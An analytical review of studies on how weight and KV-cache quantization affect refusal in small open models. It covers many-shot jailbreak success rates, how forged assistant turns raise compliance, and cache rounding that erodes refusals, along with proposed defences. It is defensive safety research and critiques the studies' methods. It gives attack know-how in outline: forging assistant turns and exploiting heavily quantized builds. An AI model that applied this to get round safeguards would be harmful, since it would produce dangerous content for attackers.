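Real models don't always follow this pattern. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?*, a 2026 study of four models, found that adding harmless examples of helpfulness could lower or raise compliance with a harmful request, depending on the model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that harmful examples moved the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal, and that the movement depended on the number of examples.

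Long runs of bad examples can also have little effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave open models between 8 and 128 examples of reckless advice and measured how often the models then gave misaligned answers more generally. Most rates were zero, and the highest was 9.6%, in Qwen3-32B with 128 examples. The long prompts often led to refusals or incoherent text instead. This test differs from asking a harmful question directly, so it does not show that these models resist many-shot attacks.

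### Up to 128 examples at six precisions

Banterhearts used the same four models, six GGUF formats and 50 harmful requests as in its multi-turn experiment, again in Ollama with greedy decoding. It placed 1, 4, 16, 64 or 128 examples of compliance before each request and presented them in two ways, for a total of 12,000 replies. The table combines both presentations, so each success rate covers 100 replies.

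| Model | Format | 1 example | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q8_0 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q4_K_M | 9% | 16% | 2% | 28% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q3_K_M | 19% | 27% | 20% | 28% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q2_K | 85% | 82% | 65% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q2_K | 11% | 10% | 62% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Q2_K | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% | 41% |
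| Llama-3.1-8B | Q2_K | 2% | 27% | 46% | 33% | 26% |

At Q4_K_M and above, the three Llama models almost never complied. Their highest rate was 4%, for Llama-3.1-8B at Q8_0 with 128 examples. At Q3_K_M, the highest rate was only 6%. Banterhearts calls these models "immune", which is too strong, because even a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

The attack was also fairly weak. Its examples came from a fixed pool of 100 template-generated ones, so prompts with 128 examples had to repeat some. These prompts averaged about 12,350 tokens, whereas *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used prompts of up to 128,000.

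Qwen2.5-1.5B is vulnerable at every precision. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 40% of the time at Q8_0 and 99% at Q2_K. But at Q2_K it already succeeded 85% of the time with one example, so the other 127 added only 14 points. The effects of rounding and examples combine more clearly in the Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, the success rate rose from 11% with one example to 72% with 128, while at Q8_0 it stayed at zero.

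Banterhearts made 100 comparisons, testing each format against Q8_0 for every model and number of examples. After correction for multiple testing, 15 were significant, 13 of them at Q2_K and two at Q3_K_M. The experiment could have missed a harmful effect of Q4_K_M on Qwen. With 128 examples, the measured change was 5 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more.

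### How many replies were really harmful?

The size of the rise at Q2_K is much less certain than its direction. A keyword rule and a Qwen2.5-7B judge both labelled the replies, but at Q2_K they agreed on only 63.5% of them (kappa = 0.13).

As with the multi-turn results, we can use these figures to calculate the other labeller's compliance rates. At Q2_K, the published success rates average 40.9%, but the other labeller found compliance in only about 6% of replies. At Q8_0, the rates are 4.6% and 0.6%. Both labellers therefore found roughly nine or ten times as much compliance at Q2_K as at Q8_0, but the labeller behind the published rates counted about seven times as many compliant replies as the other at both levels.

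Banterhearts states that the published many-shot rates come from the judge. That would be surprising, because the same judge was much stricter than the keyword rule in the multi-turn experiment. The rates look more like they came from the keyword rule. If they did, they probably include some garbled replies and some refusals in unfamiliar wording.

The lower count may be wrong too. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models label the same replies and found that three, with 8 or 9 billion weights, tended to mislabel compliance as evasion. One of the three never used the compliance label in 900 replies, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them. Banterhearts' judge is slightly smaller than these three, and a similar bias could have hidden real compliance.

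These results also conflict with the multi-turn experiment, where direct requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K 90% of the time. Here, the same 50 requests succeeded 2% of the time after one example of compliance. That example is unlikely to have made the model so much safer. The gap could come from a change of labeller, or from the apostrophe fix to the keyword rule if the multi-turn run did not yet include it. Absolute rates from the two experiments should not be compared until someone checks the replies.

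### A power law with too few points

The curve that researchers fit to many-shot results has the form

success = *a* × *N*^*b*.

Here *N* is the number of examples, *a* is the predicted success rate with one example, and *b* sets how quickly success grows. Going from 4 to 64 examples multiplies *N* by 16, so it multiplies the predicted success rate by 16^*b*. Among Banterhearts' better fits, *b* ranges from roughly 0.15 to 0.77, which gives a multiplier between about 1.5 and 8.5. The lab wanted to know whether quantization changes the exponent, or lets an attacker reach the same success rate with fewer examples.

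There is too little data to answer either question. Banterhearts fitted the curve to the logarithms of both quantities. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit leaves out every condition with no successful attacks, including most of the Llama results. At the other extreme, Qwen at Q2_K starts at 85% and has little room to rise.

Only 9 of the 24 combinations of model and format meet the report's standard for a good fit, a curve that explains more than half of the variation. Some of those nine fits are based on very few successful attacks. The curve for Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_M fits perfectly because it has only two usable points, success rates of 1% and 6%. The curve for Llama-3.1-8B at Q8_0 fits almost perfectly with three points, which represent one, two and four successful attacks out of 100.

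Even a curve fitted to all five points can differ substantially from the measured rates. The steepest curve, for Qwen at Q5_K_M, predicts 7% success with 16 examples and 21% with 64, but the measured rates were 2% and 36%. It would predict 104% at 512 examples, so the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many examples.

The 95% intervals for all nine exponents include 0.37, so the results are compatible with one exponent for every model and format, although Banterhearts concludes that the exponent changes with precision and between models. A low exponent does not mean that a model is resistant. Qwen's lowest exponent, 0.155, is at Q3_K_M, partly because the attack already succeeded 19% of the time with one example, compared with 2% at Q8_0.

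### Pasted text and real turns

The two ways of presenting the examples gave very different results. In one, the attacker puts all the examples in a single user message as plain text, with labels such as "Human" and "Assistant". In the other, the attacker sends the server a list of separate messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant, and the server puts the same markers around the attacker's invented answers as around the model's own replies.

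| Model and format | Examples | Plain text | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q2_K | 4 | 0% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q2_K | 16 | 0% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 16 | 72% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 64 | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q8_0 | 128 | 2% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q4_K_M | 128 | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q2_K | 16 | 90% | 40% |

With 16 harmful examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K complied 92% of the time when the examples were separate turns and never when they were plain text. When markers attribute the 16 answers to the assistant, the prompt looks like a conversation in which the model has already complied 16 times, whereas the same answers in plain text look like something the user pasted in. It is unclear whether the markers or the division into turns matters more. Banterhearts suggests testing this with a third format that puts the markers inside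 a single message.

The 40% success rate for Qwen at Q8_0 is therefore an average of 2% and 78%. The 78% rate applies to servers that accept separate turns, and the attack reaches it without heavy rounding.

Plain text was more effective than separate turns in 4 of the 22 comparisons that Banterhearts lists, all of them in Q2_K or Q3_K_M builds. The plain-text results can also be erratic. Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K complied 72% of the time with 16 examples, never with 64, and 56% of the time with 128. If all 50 requests used the same examples, which the fixed pool makes likely, each rate depends heavily on one set of examples, and the usual margins of error are too narrow.

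The gap between the two presentations also undermines one of Banterhearts's conclusions. Precision, model and number of examples together left 65.7% of the variation unexplained, and the report attributes this remainder to differences between the harmful requests. But the calculation omitted how the examples were presented, so that effect is part of the 65.7%, along with interactions between the other factors.

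### Controlling who writes the assistant's turns

These results suggest that a public service should not let users write the assistant's side of a conversation. It can store the history itself and accept only the user's next message. Many APIs instead require the client to send the whole history each time, so they need a way to check that the model wrote the assistant turns.

Banterhearts Research Lab proposes that a gateway in front of the model look for lists of messages inside a user's input and flag those with more than five assistant turns. The operator could then block the request, convert the turns into plain text, or let it through and log it. The limit of five may be too high, since attacks with four examples had a 54% success rate against Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K. Converting the turns could also make attacks more successful on a badly damaged model. For Qwen at Q2_K with 16 examples,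 attacks in plain text succeeded more than twice as often as those in separate turns.

Banterhearts also recommends limiting prompts to about 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for 16 of the tested examples but not 64. In its own tests, attacks with 16 examples succeeded 62% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K and 46% against Llama-3.1-8B. These results contradict its claim that the limit would remove the many-shot threat for Llama models at every precision.

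*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes a defence that adds text instead of removing it, by placing one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. This substantially reduced attack success on open models and on models behind commercial interfaces, and largely preserved their usefulness. An operator could add the example without changing the weights, but would need to test it at the precision in use.

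### Did the server cut the longest prompts?

In Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K, success peaked at 16 examples and then fell. With separate turns, it fell from 92% to 66% at 64 examples and 52% at 128. Given the usual margins of error, the first drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be. Banterhearts attributes the decline to the model's limited attention span and treats it as a natural defence. But Llama-3.1-8B can accept about 128,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest prompts here.

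The server may instead have cut the prompts before they reached the model. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default limit of about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, and Banterhearts used a card with 12 GB. Before version 0.6.7, the default was only 2,048 tokens, according to a software note by tidely in *ollama*. Banterhearts lists its Ollama version only as 0.6 or later.

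An operator might not notice the cut. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that Ollama drops the oldest messages without returning an error. It can also shorten a single long message. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user posted a log showing a prompt cut from 4,339 tokens to 4,096.

The many-shot prompts averaged about 6,260 tokens with 64 examples and 12,350 with 128, so neither would fit within the default limit. At about 95 tokens per example, only about 40 examples would have reached the model in either case. The configuration printed in the report does not set a context length. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 127* (2026), which tested speed on a 12 GB laptop card a few weeks earlier, did set one. The lab therefore knew about the setting, and the many-shot code may have used it even though the many-shot report doesn't list it.

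The results give mixed evidence. If the server had cut both prompts to about 40 examples, 64 and 128 examples should have produced similar success rates. The rates were roughly similar for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Llama-3.2-3B at Q2_K, where success with separate turns was at most 14% with 64 examples and 76% with 128. The two shortened prompts would have contained different examples, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

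Truncation also can't fully explain the fall in Llama-3.1-8B's success rate. Forty examples are still more than 16, so the rate should have levelled off instead of dropping. An older limit of 2,048 tokens would leave about 20 examples, which should also give a rate similar to that for 16. Another factor would have to contribute, such as which examples remained. The model may also have started to refuse or write nonsense after so many harmful exchanges, as happened in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

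Response times don't show whether the server discarded most of the longer prompt. Llama-3.1-8B at Q8_0 took 1.26 seconds on average with 16 examples and 1.46 seconds with 128, a small increase for a prompt nearly eight times as long. That could mean the server discarded most of it, but a server can also save time by reusing its stored work on examples it has already processed for an earlier request.

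The answer is probably in the full configuration file or the server's count of processed tokens. Without either, the fall after 16 examples is poor evidence that long prompts protect a model. The comparison of plain text with separate turns at 16 examples is much more reliable, because those prompts averaged only about 1,600 tokens and would generally fit within either default limit.

### Harmless text before the request

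In another 3,000 tests, Banterhearts put about 500, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of harmless text containing no examples of compliance before each request. These tests covered all six formats except Q5_K_M. Each rate below is based on 50 replies.

| Model | Format | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q8_0 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q4_K_M | 10% | 12% | 20% |
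| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q3_K_M | 12% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q2_K | 62% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q2_K | 20% | 30% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Q2_K | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Q2_K | 4% | 8% | 12% |

In the other formats, the Llama models complied with at most 4% of requests, however long the text was. At Q2_K, longer text clearly raised the attack success rate for Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B. The changes in the two larger Llama models amounted to three or four replies, so they could easily be due to chance.

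Banterhearts summarises these results with a "context dilution slope", the change in success for each extra bit per weight. For Qwen, success falls by 15 percentage points per bit. This slope mostly measures the overall effect of precision, so it would be steep even if the length of the text made no difference.

A more direct measure is how much attack success rises between 500 and 4,000 tokens at each precision. For Qwen, it rises by 2 points at Q8_0, 10 at Q4_K_M, 22 at Q3_K_M and 38 at Q2_K, which suggests that heavy rounding makes long harmless text more useful to an attacker in this model. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rises by 2 to 4 points in every format except Q2_K, where it rises by 32.

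The experiment had no condition without added text, so it can compare longer text with shorter text but cannot show whether adding text helps at all. Banterhearts Research Lab lists a no-text condition in its later synthesis, but the original design and results do not include one. The doubts about labelling also apply here, especially to the 100% rate for Qwen at Q2_K.

These prompts resemble those of systems that place retrieved documents before a user's question. Qwen's 20% rate at Q4_K_M is a reason to test such systems with documents of realistic length. It is not firm evidence that rounding does harm, since it represents only 10 replies out of 50, compared with 4 out of 50 (8%) at Q8_0.

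### Does quantization weaken long-context ability?

Banterhearts designed the harmless-text test around the idea that quantized models attend less well to distant text and may fail to apply their safety training late in a prompt. Independent evidence suggests that any such weakness is unlikely to matter much at 4 bits and moderate lengths. In *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?*, Kurtić, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) reported that 4-bit and 8-bit models kept more than 99% of their accuracy on prompts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The 4-bit models did worse at 128,000 tokens, but the unquantized models also struggled at that length.

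All of Banterhearts' prompts were much shorter than 64,000 tokens. The small changes it found in the Llama models at Q4_K_M are consistent with those accuracy results, although Kurtić and colleagues measured ordinary tasks, not refusal. Their results do not extend to Q2_K, where Banterhearts found most of its clear changes.

Quantization that damages a model's long-context ability could weaken a many-shot attack even as refusal also declines, because the attack works only if the model can learn from examples spread across a long prompt. This might contribute to the uneven results at Q2_K, but a test would need to measure both refusal and learning from long prompts in the same build. It would also need to vary the precision of the KV cache, which Banterhearts did not do here, because operators may round the cache to make room for long prompts.

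## Rounding the KV cache: eleven models and a conflicting result

An operator can fit longer prompts on the same GPU by rounding the KV cache and leaving the weights unchanged. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes doing this for Kimi K2.6. An 8-bit cache let the servers hold 1.37 million tokens in memory, up from about 686,000.

Xu and colleagues found that rounding the cache can make a model stop refusing, at 6 bits in one model and only at 2 bits in others. The evidence for 8-bit floating point (FP8) conflicts. Xu and colleagues measured large losses in one Qwen model, while a second lab found almost no change in most of its tests on smaller models. The two labs' tests overlap so little that both results could be right.

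### Where refusal gives way

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They kept the weights at 16 bits, rounded each key and value as the model produced it, and converted it back before attention used it. Their 1,894 prompts come from five sets and are not all harmful, since 541 test ordinary instruction-following and 250 only look dangerous.

The table below shows the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests. WildGuard, a classifier that recognises refusals, labelled the responses.

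| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Lost at 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
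| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Rounding the KV cache to 8 bits changes almost nothing, and at 2 bits every model loses at least half its refusals. The models differ widely between those two settings. Gemma-2-9B keeps more than 99% of its refusals at 3 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B loses nine in ten at 4 bits.

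Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals start to fail at 6 bits. On a smaller set of 63 prompts, the model lost 5 of its 18 refusals of direct harmful requests and 8 of its 15 refusals of jailbreaks. An ordinary quality check would have caught this, because perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 and the share of instruction-following tests the model passed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. That share had already dropped by about 10 points at 8 bits, when the model still kept nearly all its refusals.

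It is also unclear how much usable harmful text the 4-bit Qwen model writes. Its perplexity is about 45,000, so its predictions on ordinary text are roughly as uncertain as a random choice among 45,000 equally likely tokens. WildGuard classified only 10% of the model's replies to AdvBench requests as refusals, but 97% of its replies to the safe prompts that look dangerous. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a lost ability to tell the two apart. The same pattern could appear if the replies were incoherent and the classifier labeled them differently depending on the prompt.

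Human labels count against that second explanation. Two annotators checked 200 replies from four models, including this one, under a rule that treats nonsense as refusal. They agreed with WildGuard on 62 of the 68 replies it had labeled as compliance. Xu and colleagues also recalculated the loss rates with human labels and found almost no difference. However, three of the four rates changed by exactly one prompt, and the fourth did not change. The human labels therefore seem to have replaced WildGuard's only for the sampled replies, so the recalculation adds little to the original check.

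### Refusals lost and refusals gained

The paper's main example of a hidden failure is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The 15.2% counts only the 50 prompts where a refusal became compliance. About 44 other prompts changed from compliance to refusal, so Mistral's refusal rate on the 520 AdvBench requests fell only from 63.1% with a 16-bit cache to 61.9% with a 4-bit one. Chance could easily produce that net loss of 6 refusals.

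As with the balanced label flips described earlier, this makes Mistral less predictable at 4 bits but does not show that it is easier to exploit.

Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence that perplexity can understate a loss of refusals. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by 26%, from 5.30 to 6.66, while its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%. About 96 prompts switched from refusal to compliance and 6 from compliance to refusal. DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini also had large net losses at 3 bits, but their perplexity rose about ninefold and fivefold, which made those failures easy to notice.

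### How one wide channel erases a narrow one

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to the outlier channels described earlier. When all the channels in a layer share one scale, the widest determines the step:

step = *R* / (2^*b* − 1),

where *R* is the range of the widest channel, from its lowest value to its highest across the tokens, and *b* is the number of bits.

Suppose one channel runs from 0 to 16, and another, which helps the model recognise harmful requests, runs from 0 to 0.5. At 3 bits there are seven steps, so each is 16/7, or about 2.29. Every value in the narrow channel is less than half a step from zero, so they all round to zero. If the narrow channel has its own scale, its step is 0.5/7, or about 0.07, and most of the information survives:

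| Original value in the narrow channel | Shared scale | Own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.43 |

The wide channel gains nothing from a separate scale, because it already set the shared one. So the benefit of separate scales depends on which channels carry refusal. For the channels that matter, the share of the squared rounding error that separate scales remove is

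1 − (average of *R*_c²) / *R*²,

where *R*_c is the range of each of those channels. In the example this is 1 − 0.5²/16², or 99.9%. The formula assumes that values spread over several steps, which is not true of the narrow channel here. A direct calculation with evenly spread values gives 99.5%, so the conclusion is the same.

Giving each token its own scale does not solve the problem, because the token's wide and narrow channels still share that scale. The results in the first table came from this method.

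In most of the models, rounding the keys accounted for most of the lost refusals. Rounding only Qwen's keys to 4 bits removed 92.2% of its AdvBench refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the keys at 16 bits and rounding the values to 4, which would average 10 bits per number. They recommend this only for models like Qwen, Llama and Gemma, because Mistral-7B lost 8.8% of its refusals when they rounded the values alone.

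Xu and colleagues also claim more broadly that the features behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's internal state as a whole. They argue that perplexity depends on the whole state, while refusal depends on a few directions. If those directions carry a fraction α of the average signal strength per dimension, the same noise does 1/α times as much damage to them, relative to their signal. This reasoning is sound if the noise is equally strong in every direction. But they did not measure α. They chose a range of 0.001 to 0.01 because it would explain the gap between refusal and perplexity. The range is therefore a hypothesis, and Qwen's early loss of instruction-following does not fit it well.

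### Per-Channel Reduction

To find out which kind of channel carries refusal in a given model, Xu and colleagues first round the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and count the lost refusals. The layer with the largest loss is the critical layer. They then round that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate the Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

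PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the critical layer is the first. Rounding only that layer lost 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with separate scales, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%. The method also counts how many other layers cause losses on their own, because repairing one layer achieves little if the damage builds up across many. It uses these two measurements to sort models into three types of failure and choose a repair.

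| Failure type | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Outlier-crushes-safety": narrow channels carry refusal | PCR above 70%, few sensitive layers | One scale per group of 64 channels (Group-64) |
| "Outlier-as-safety": wide channels carry refusal | PCR below 30% | 16-bit cache in the critical layers |
| "Multi-layer dilution": many layers contribute | PCR above 70%, four or more layers that each lose over 20% of refusals | 16-bit cache in the worst layers, Group-64 in the rest |

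Models with a PCR between 30% and 70% get a mixture of 16-bit layers and Group-64. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 50%, so the study included no clear case of the second type.

The repairs worked well in several models. The next table shows AdvBench refusals lost before and after repair, at a precision where each model had begun to fail.

| Model | Cache | PCR | Repair | Lost before | Lost after |
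|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 54.5% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 100% | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2-bit | 75.0% | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | 87.5% | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3-bit | 50.0% | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
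| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | 88.9% | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 76.9% | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

These are reductions of 52% to 98%. The ninth model in this part of the study, Llama-3.1-8B, had lost only four refusals at 4 bits, so there was little to repair. On a tenth model from a new family, OLMo-2-7B, the method selected Group-64, which cut the loss from 64.3% to 1.8% on the 63-prompt set.

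The results show that the repairs can work, but they are weaker evidence that PCR picks the right repair. The rule would keep at least one layer of Yi-1.5-9B at 16 bits, yet the reported repair is Group-64 alone. For some models, PCR is also based on very few prompts. Gemma's 100% comes from separate scales reducing its lost refusals from three to zero.

Qwen is the most worrying case. On the 520 AdvBench prompts, rounding its first layer lost 427 refusals with a shared scale and 110 with separate scales, which gives a PCR of 74% instead of 54.5%. Only two layers lost more than 20% of refusals on that set, so an operator who used AdvBench for the diagnosis would choose Group-64 under the published cutoffs. That repair does almost nothing for Qwen, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals when Xu and colleagues tried it.

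The repairs with 16-bit layers also use more memory than the paper states. Its overhead figures, 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, are the shares of layers left at 16 bits. Since a 16-bit layer takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit one, Qwen's cache actually grows by about 21%, to an average of 4.9 bits, which is still a good trade. Phi's cache triples, to 9.1 bits. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it lost only 0.6% of refusals.

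Operators can also use KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale. It cut Qwen's loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and did not increase the loss in any of the eight models tested. PCR only roughly predicted how much KIVI would help, since DeepSeek has one of the highest PCR values but still lost 66.4% of its refusals at 2 bits with KIVI.

A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests also helped at 4 bits and reduced Mistral-7B's loss from 15.2% to 0.6%. The published percentages imply that this prompt raised Mistral's refusals with a 16-bit cache from 328 to about 512 out of 520, so it probably made the model's refusals firmer even without rounding. At 2 bits, the same prompt increased the loss in four of nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

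### Conversations, long prompts and a mixture-of-experts model

Long conversations leave more rounded entries in the cache, which could weaken refusals further, but the multi-turn test mentioned earlier doesn't clearly show this. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals across 12 scripted conversations, and Mistral-7B lost none. Xu and colleagues describe this as an amplified effect, but Qwen lost a larger share, 90.3%, on single prompts. Mistral could also have kept all six of its refusals by chance. If it lost each one with a probability of 15.2%, as on AdvBench, this would happen about 37% of the time.

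Longer prompts didn't clearly increase the loss of refusals either. With 512 to 8,192 tokens of harmless text before each request, Qwen lost 91% to 100% of its refusals at 4 bits and Mistral lost 1.5% to 13.8%, with no steady trend. Those lengths are short by current standards. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* tested long-context retrieval, not refusal, and found that a 3-bit cache lowered the score from 45.8% to 31.2%, with most of the damage between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It is not yet known whether refusal also weakens at those lengths.

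Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of several parallel sub-networks, a design many of the largest current models use. No single layer dominates. Rounding one layer's cache alone removed more than 10% of refusals for 19 of the 32 layers, and 21.9% for the worst. With the whole cache at 4 bits, the model lost 10.6% of its AdvBench refusals but gained as many new ones, so its refusal rate stayed at 72.7%. The rate rose to 77.5% at 3 bits and fell to 6.5% at 2 bits.

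This pattern resembles Mistral-7B's, and the experts may have little to do with it. They replace a part of each layer other than attention, so all tokens still share the same attention and the same kind of cache. One mixture-of-experts model isn't enough to tell how others would behave.

### The FP8 conflict

The experiments above simulate rounding to whole-number grids. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench prompts in the serving program vLLM, using vLLM's real FP8 cache formats. The model refused 99 of the prompts with a 16-bit cache. It no longer refused 30 of those 99 (30.3%) with the E5M2 format, and 7 (7.1%) with E4M3.

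E5M2 has one fewer mantissa bit than E4M3. Between 8 and 16, for example, E5M2 stores only 8, 10, 12 and 14, while E4M3 stores every whole number from 8 to 15. A key of 8.9 becomes 8 in E5M2 and 9 in E4M3.

The crushed-channel explanation does not fit this result well. FP8's errors are largest in the largest values, so a wide channel does not erase a narrow one. The losses suggest that Qwen's wide channels also matter for refusal. Consistent with this, rounding only the widest 5% of channels in Qwen's first layer to 3 bits lost 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% lost none.

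By contrast, Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, compared 16-bit and FP8 (E4M3) caches in three small models and found no statistically significant change in safety in any of them.

| | Xu and colleagues | *Technical Report 145* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Formats | E4M3 and E5M2 | E4M3 |
| vLLM version | 0.13.0 | 0.19.1 |
| GPU | RTX 3090 | RTX 4080 Laptop |
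| Main test, per model | 100 harmful requests | 1,003 prompts, including questions on bias, facts and general knowledge |
| Labels | WildGuard | Rules and a general-purpose judge (kappa 0.43) |
| Main measure | Share of refusals lost | Net change in a combined safety score |

Kadadekar set a margin of 3 percentage points for treating the two caches as equivalent. The two Llama models passed, with drops of 0.39 and 0.58 points, but Qwen2.5-1.5B failed, with a drop of 3.09.

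On the 100 AdvBench prompts alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 6.0 points, more than its combined score did. Stated the same way, Xu and colleagues' E4M3 result is also a 6-point drop, from 99 refusals to 93. These are the two labs' most similar tests, run on two models from the same family.

Neither drop is well established. In Xu and colleagues' test, 7 prompts changed towards compliance and 1 towards refusal. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence for the E5M2 result is far stronger, with 30 changes towards compliance and none towards refusal, but Kadadekar did not test that format.

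### Tests with no room to fall

In Technical Report 149, Kadadekar then repeated the E4M3 comparison on four widely used prompt sets: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. Kadadekar's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* summarises this follow-up. The results were equivalent within 3 points for all 12 combinations of model and prompt set. The pooled odds ratio was 0.81 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.70), where 1 means no difference.

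*Technical Report 152*, a later pilot from the same research programme, shows why such results may be less reassuring than they look. It tested three small models on the same four sets under several serving conditions. On the three sets of harmful requests, every model refused every prompt with both caches. A larger version of the pilot found no changed labels in 8,976 pairs of replies to harmful requests.

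That result is surprising because some of those pairs used random sampling, which normally changes a few labels even when nothing else differs. Either the requests were so easy to refuse that a moderate weakening would not show, or the judges labelled nearly everything as a refusal. Xu and colleagues found that the larger Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 62.5% of their HarmBench prompts with a 16-bit cache. The two labs used different selections of HarmBench prompts and different judges, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

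The pilot found changes only on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that look dangerous. FP8 made 17 replies worse and 6 better, all from the two Qwen models. A worse reply usually means that the model refused a harmless question, so this is not evidence of exploitation. The result suggests that Qwen models are more sensitive to an FP8 cache than Llama models are, which fits both labs' other results.

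The synthesis recommends E4M3 caches for models with 1 to 4 billion weights, without requiring a new safety test for each serving setting it covered. *Technical Report 145* had advised operators to run a paired test on their own workload first. The earlier advice is safer because the later tests left little room for a loss to appear.

### An experiment that would settle it

The two labs' FP8 tests share only one format and no models. A useful experiment would run Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and Llama models of similar sizes, each with a 16-bit, an E4M3 and an E5M2 cache. Every run would use the same judge and the same prompts, including jailbreaks that the models refuse only about half the time, and a person would check the labels that changed.

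The experiment should also run both vLLM versions on the same GPU. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* explains that E4M3 covers a limited range and usually needs a scale factor, and that the version it describes allows only one factor per tensor. A badly chosen factor could cut off Qwen's large keys. Hardware can also matter, since vLLM's developers found that FP8 sums of about 100,000 or more terms lost precision on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The experiment should therefore record the scale factors and repeat a few conditions on a second GPU.

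If only the 7B Qwen model loses refusals in E4M3, the conflict comes from the choice of models. If Qwen2.5-1.5B loses just as many on the harder prompts, Kadadekar's test sets were too easy or too mixed. If the loss disappears in the newer vLLM version, the software caused it. With 520 prompts and labels changing on about 8% of them, the margin of error on the net change would be about 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for 100 prompts.

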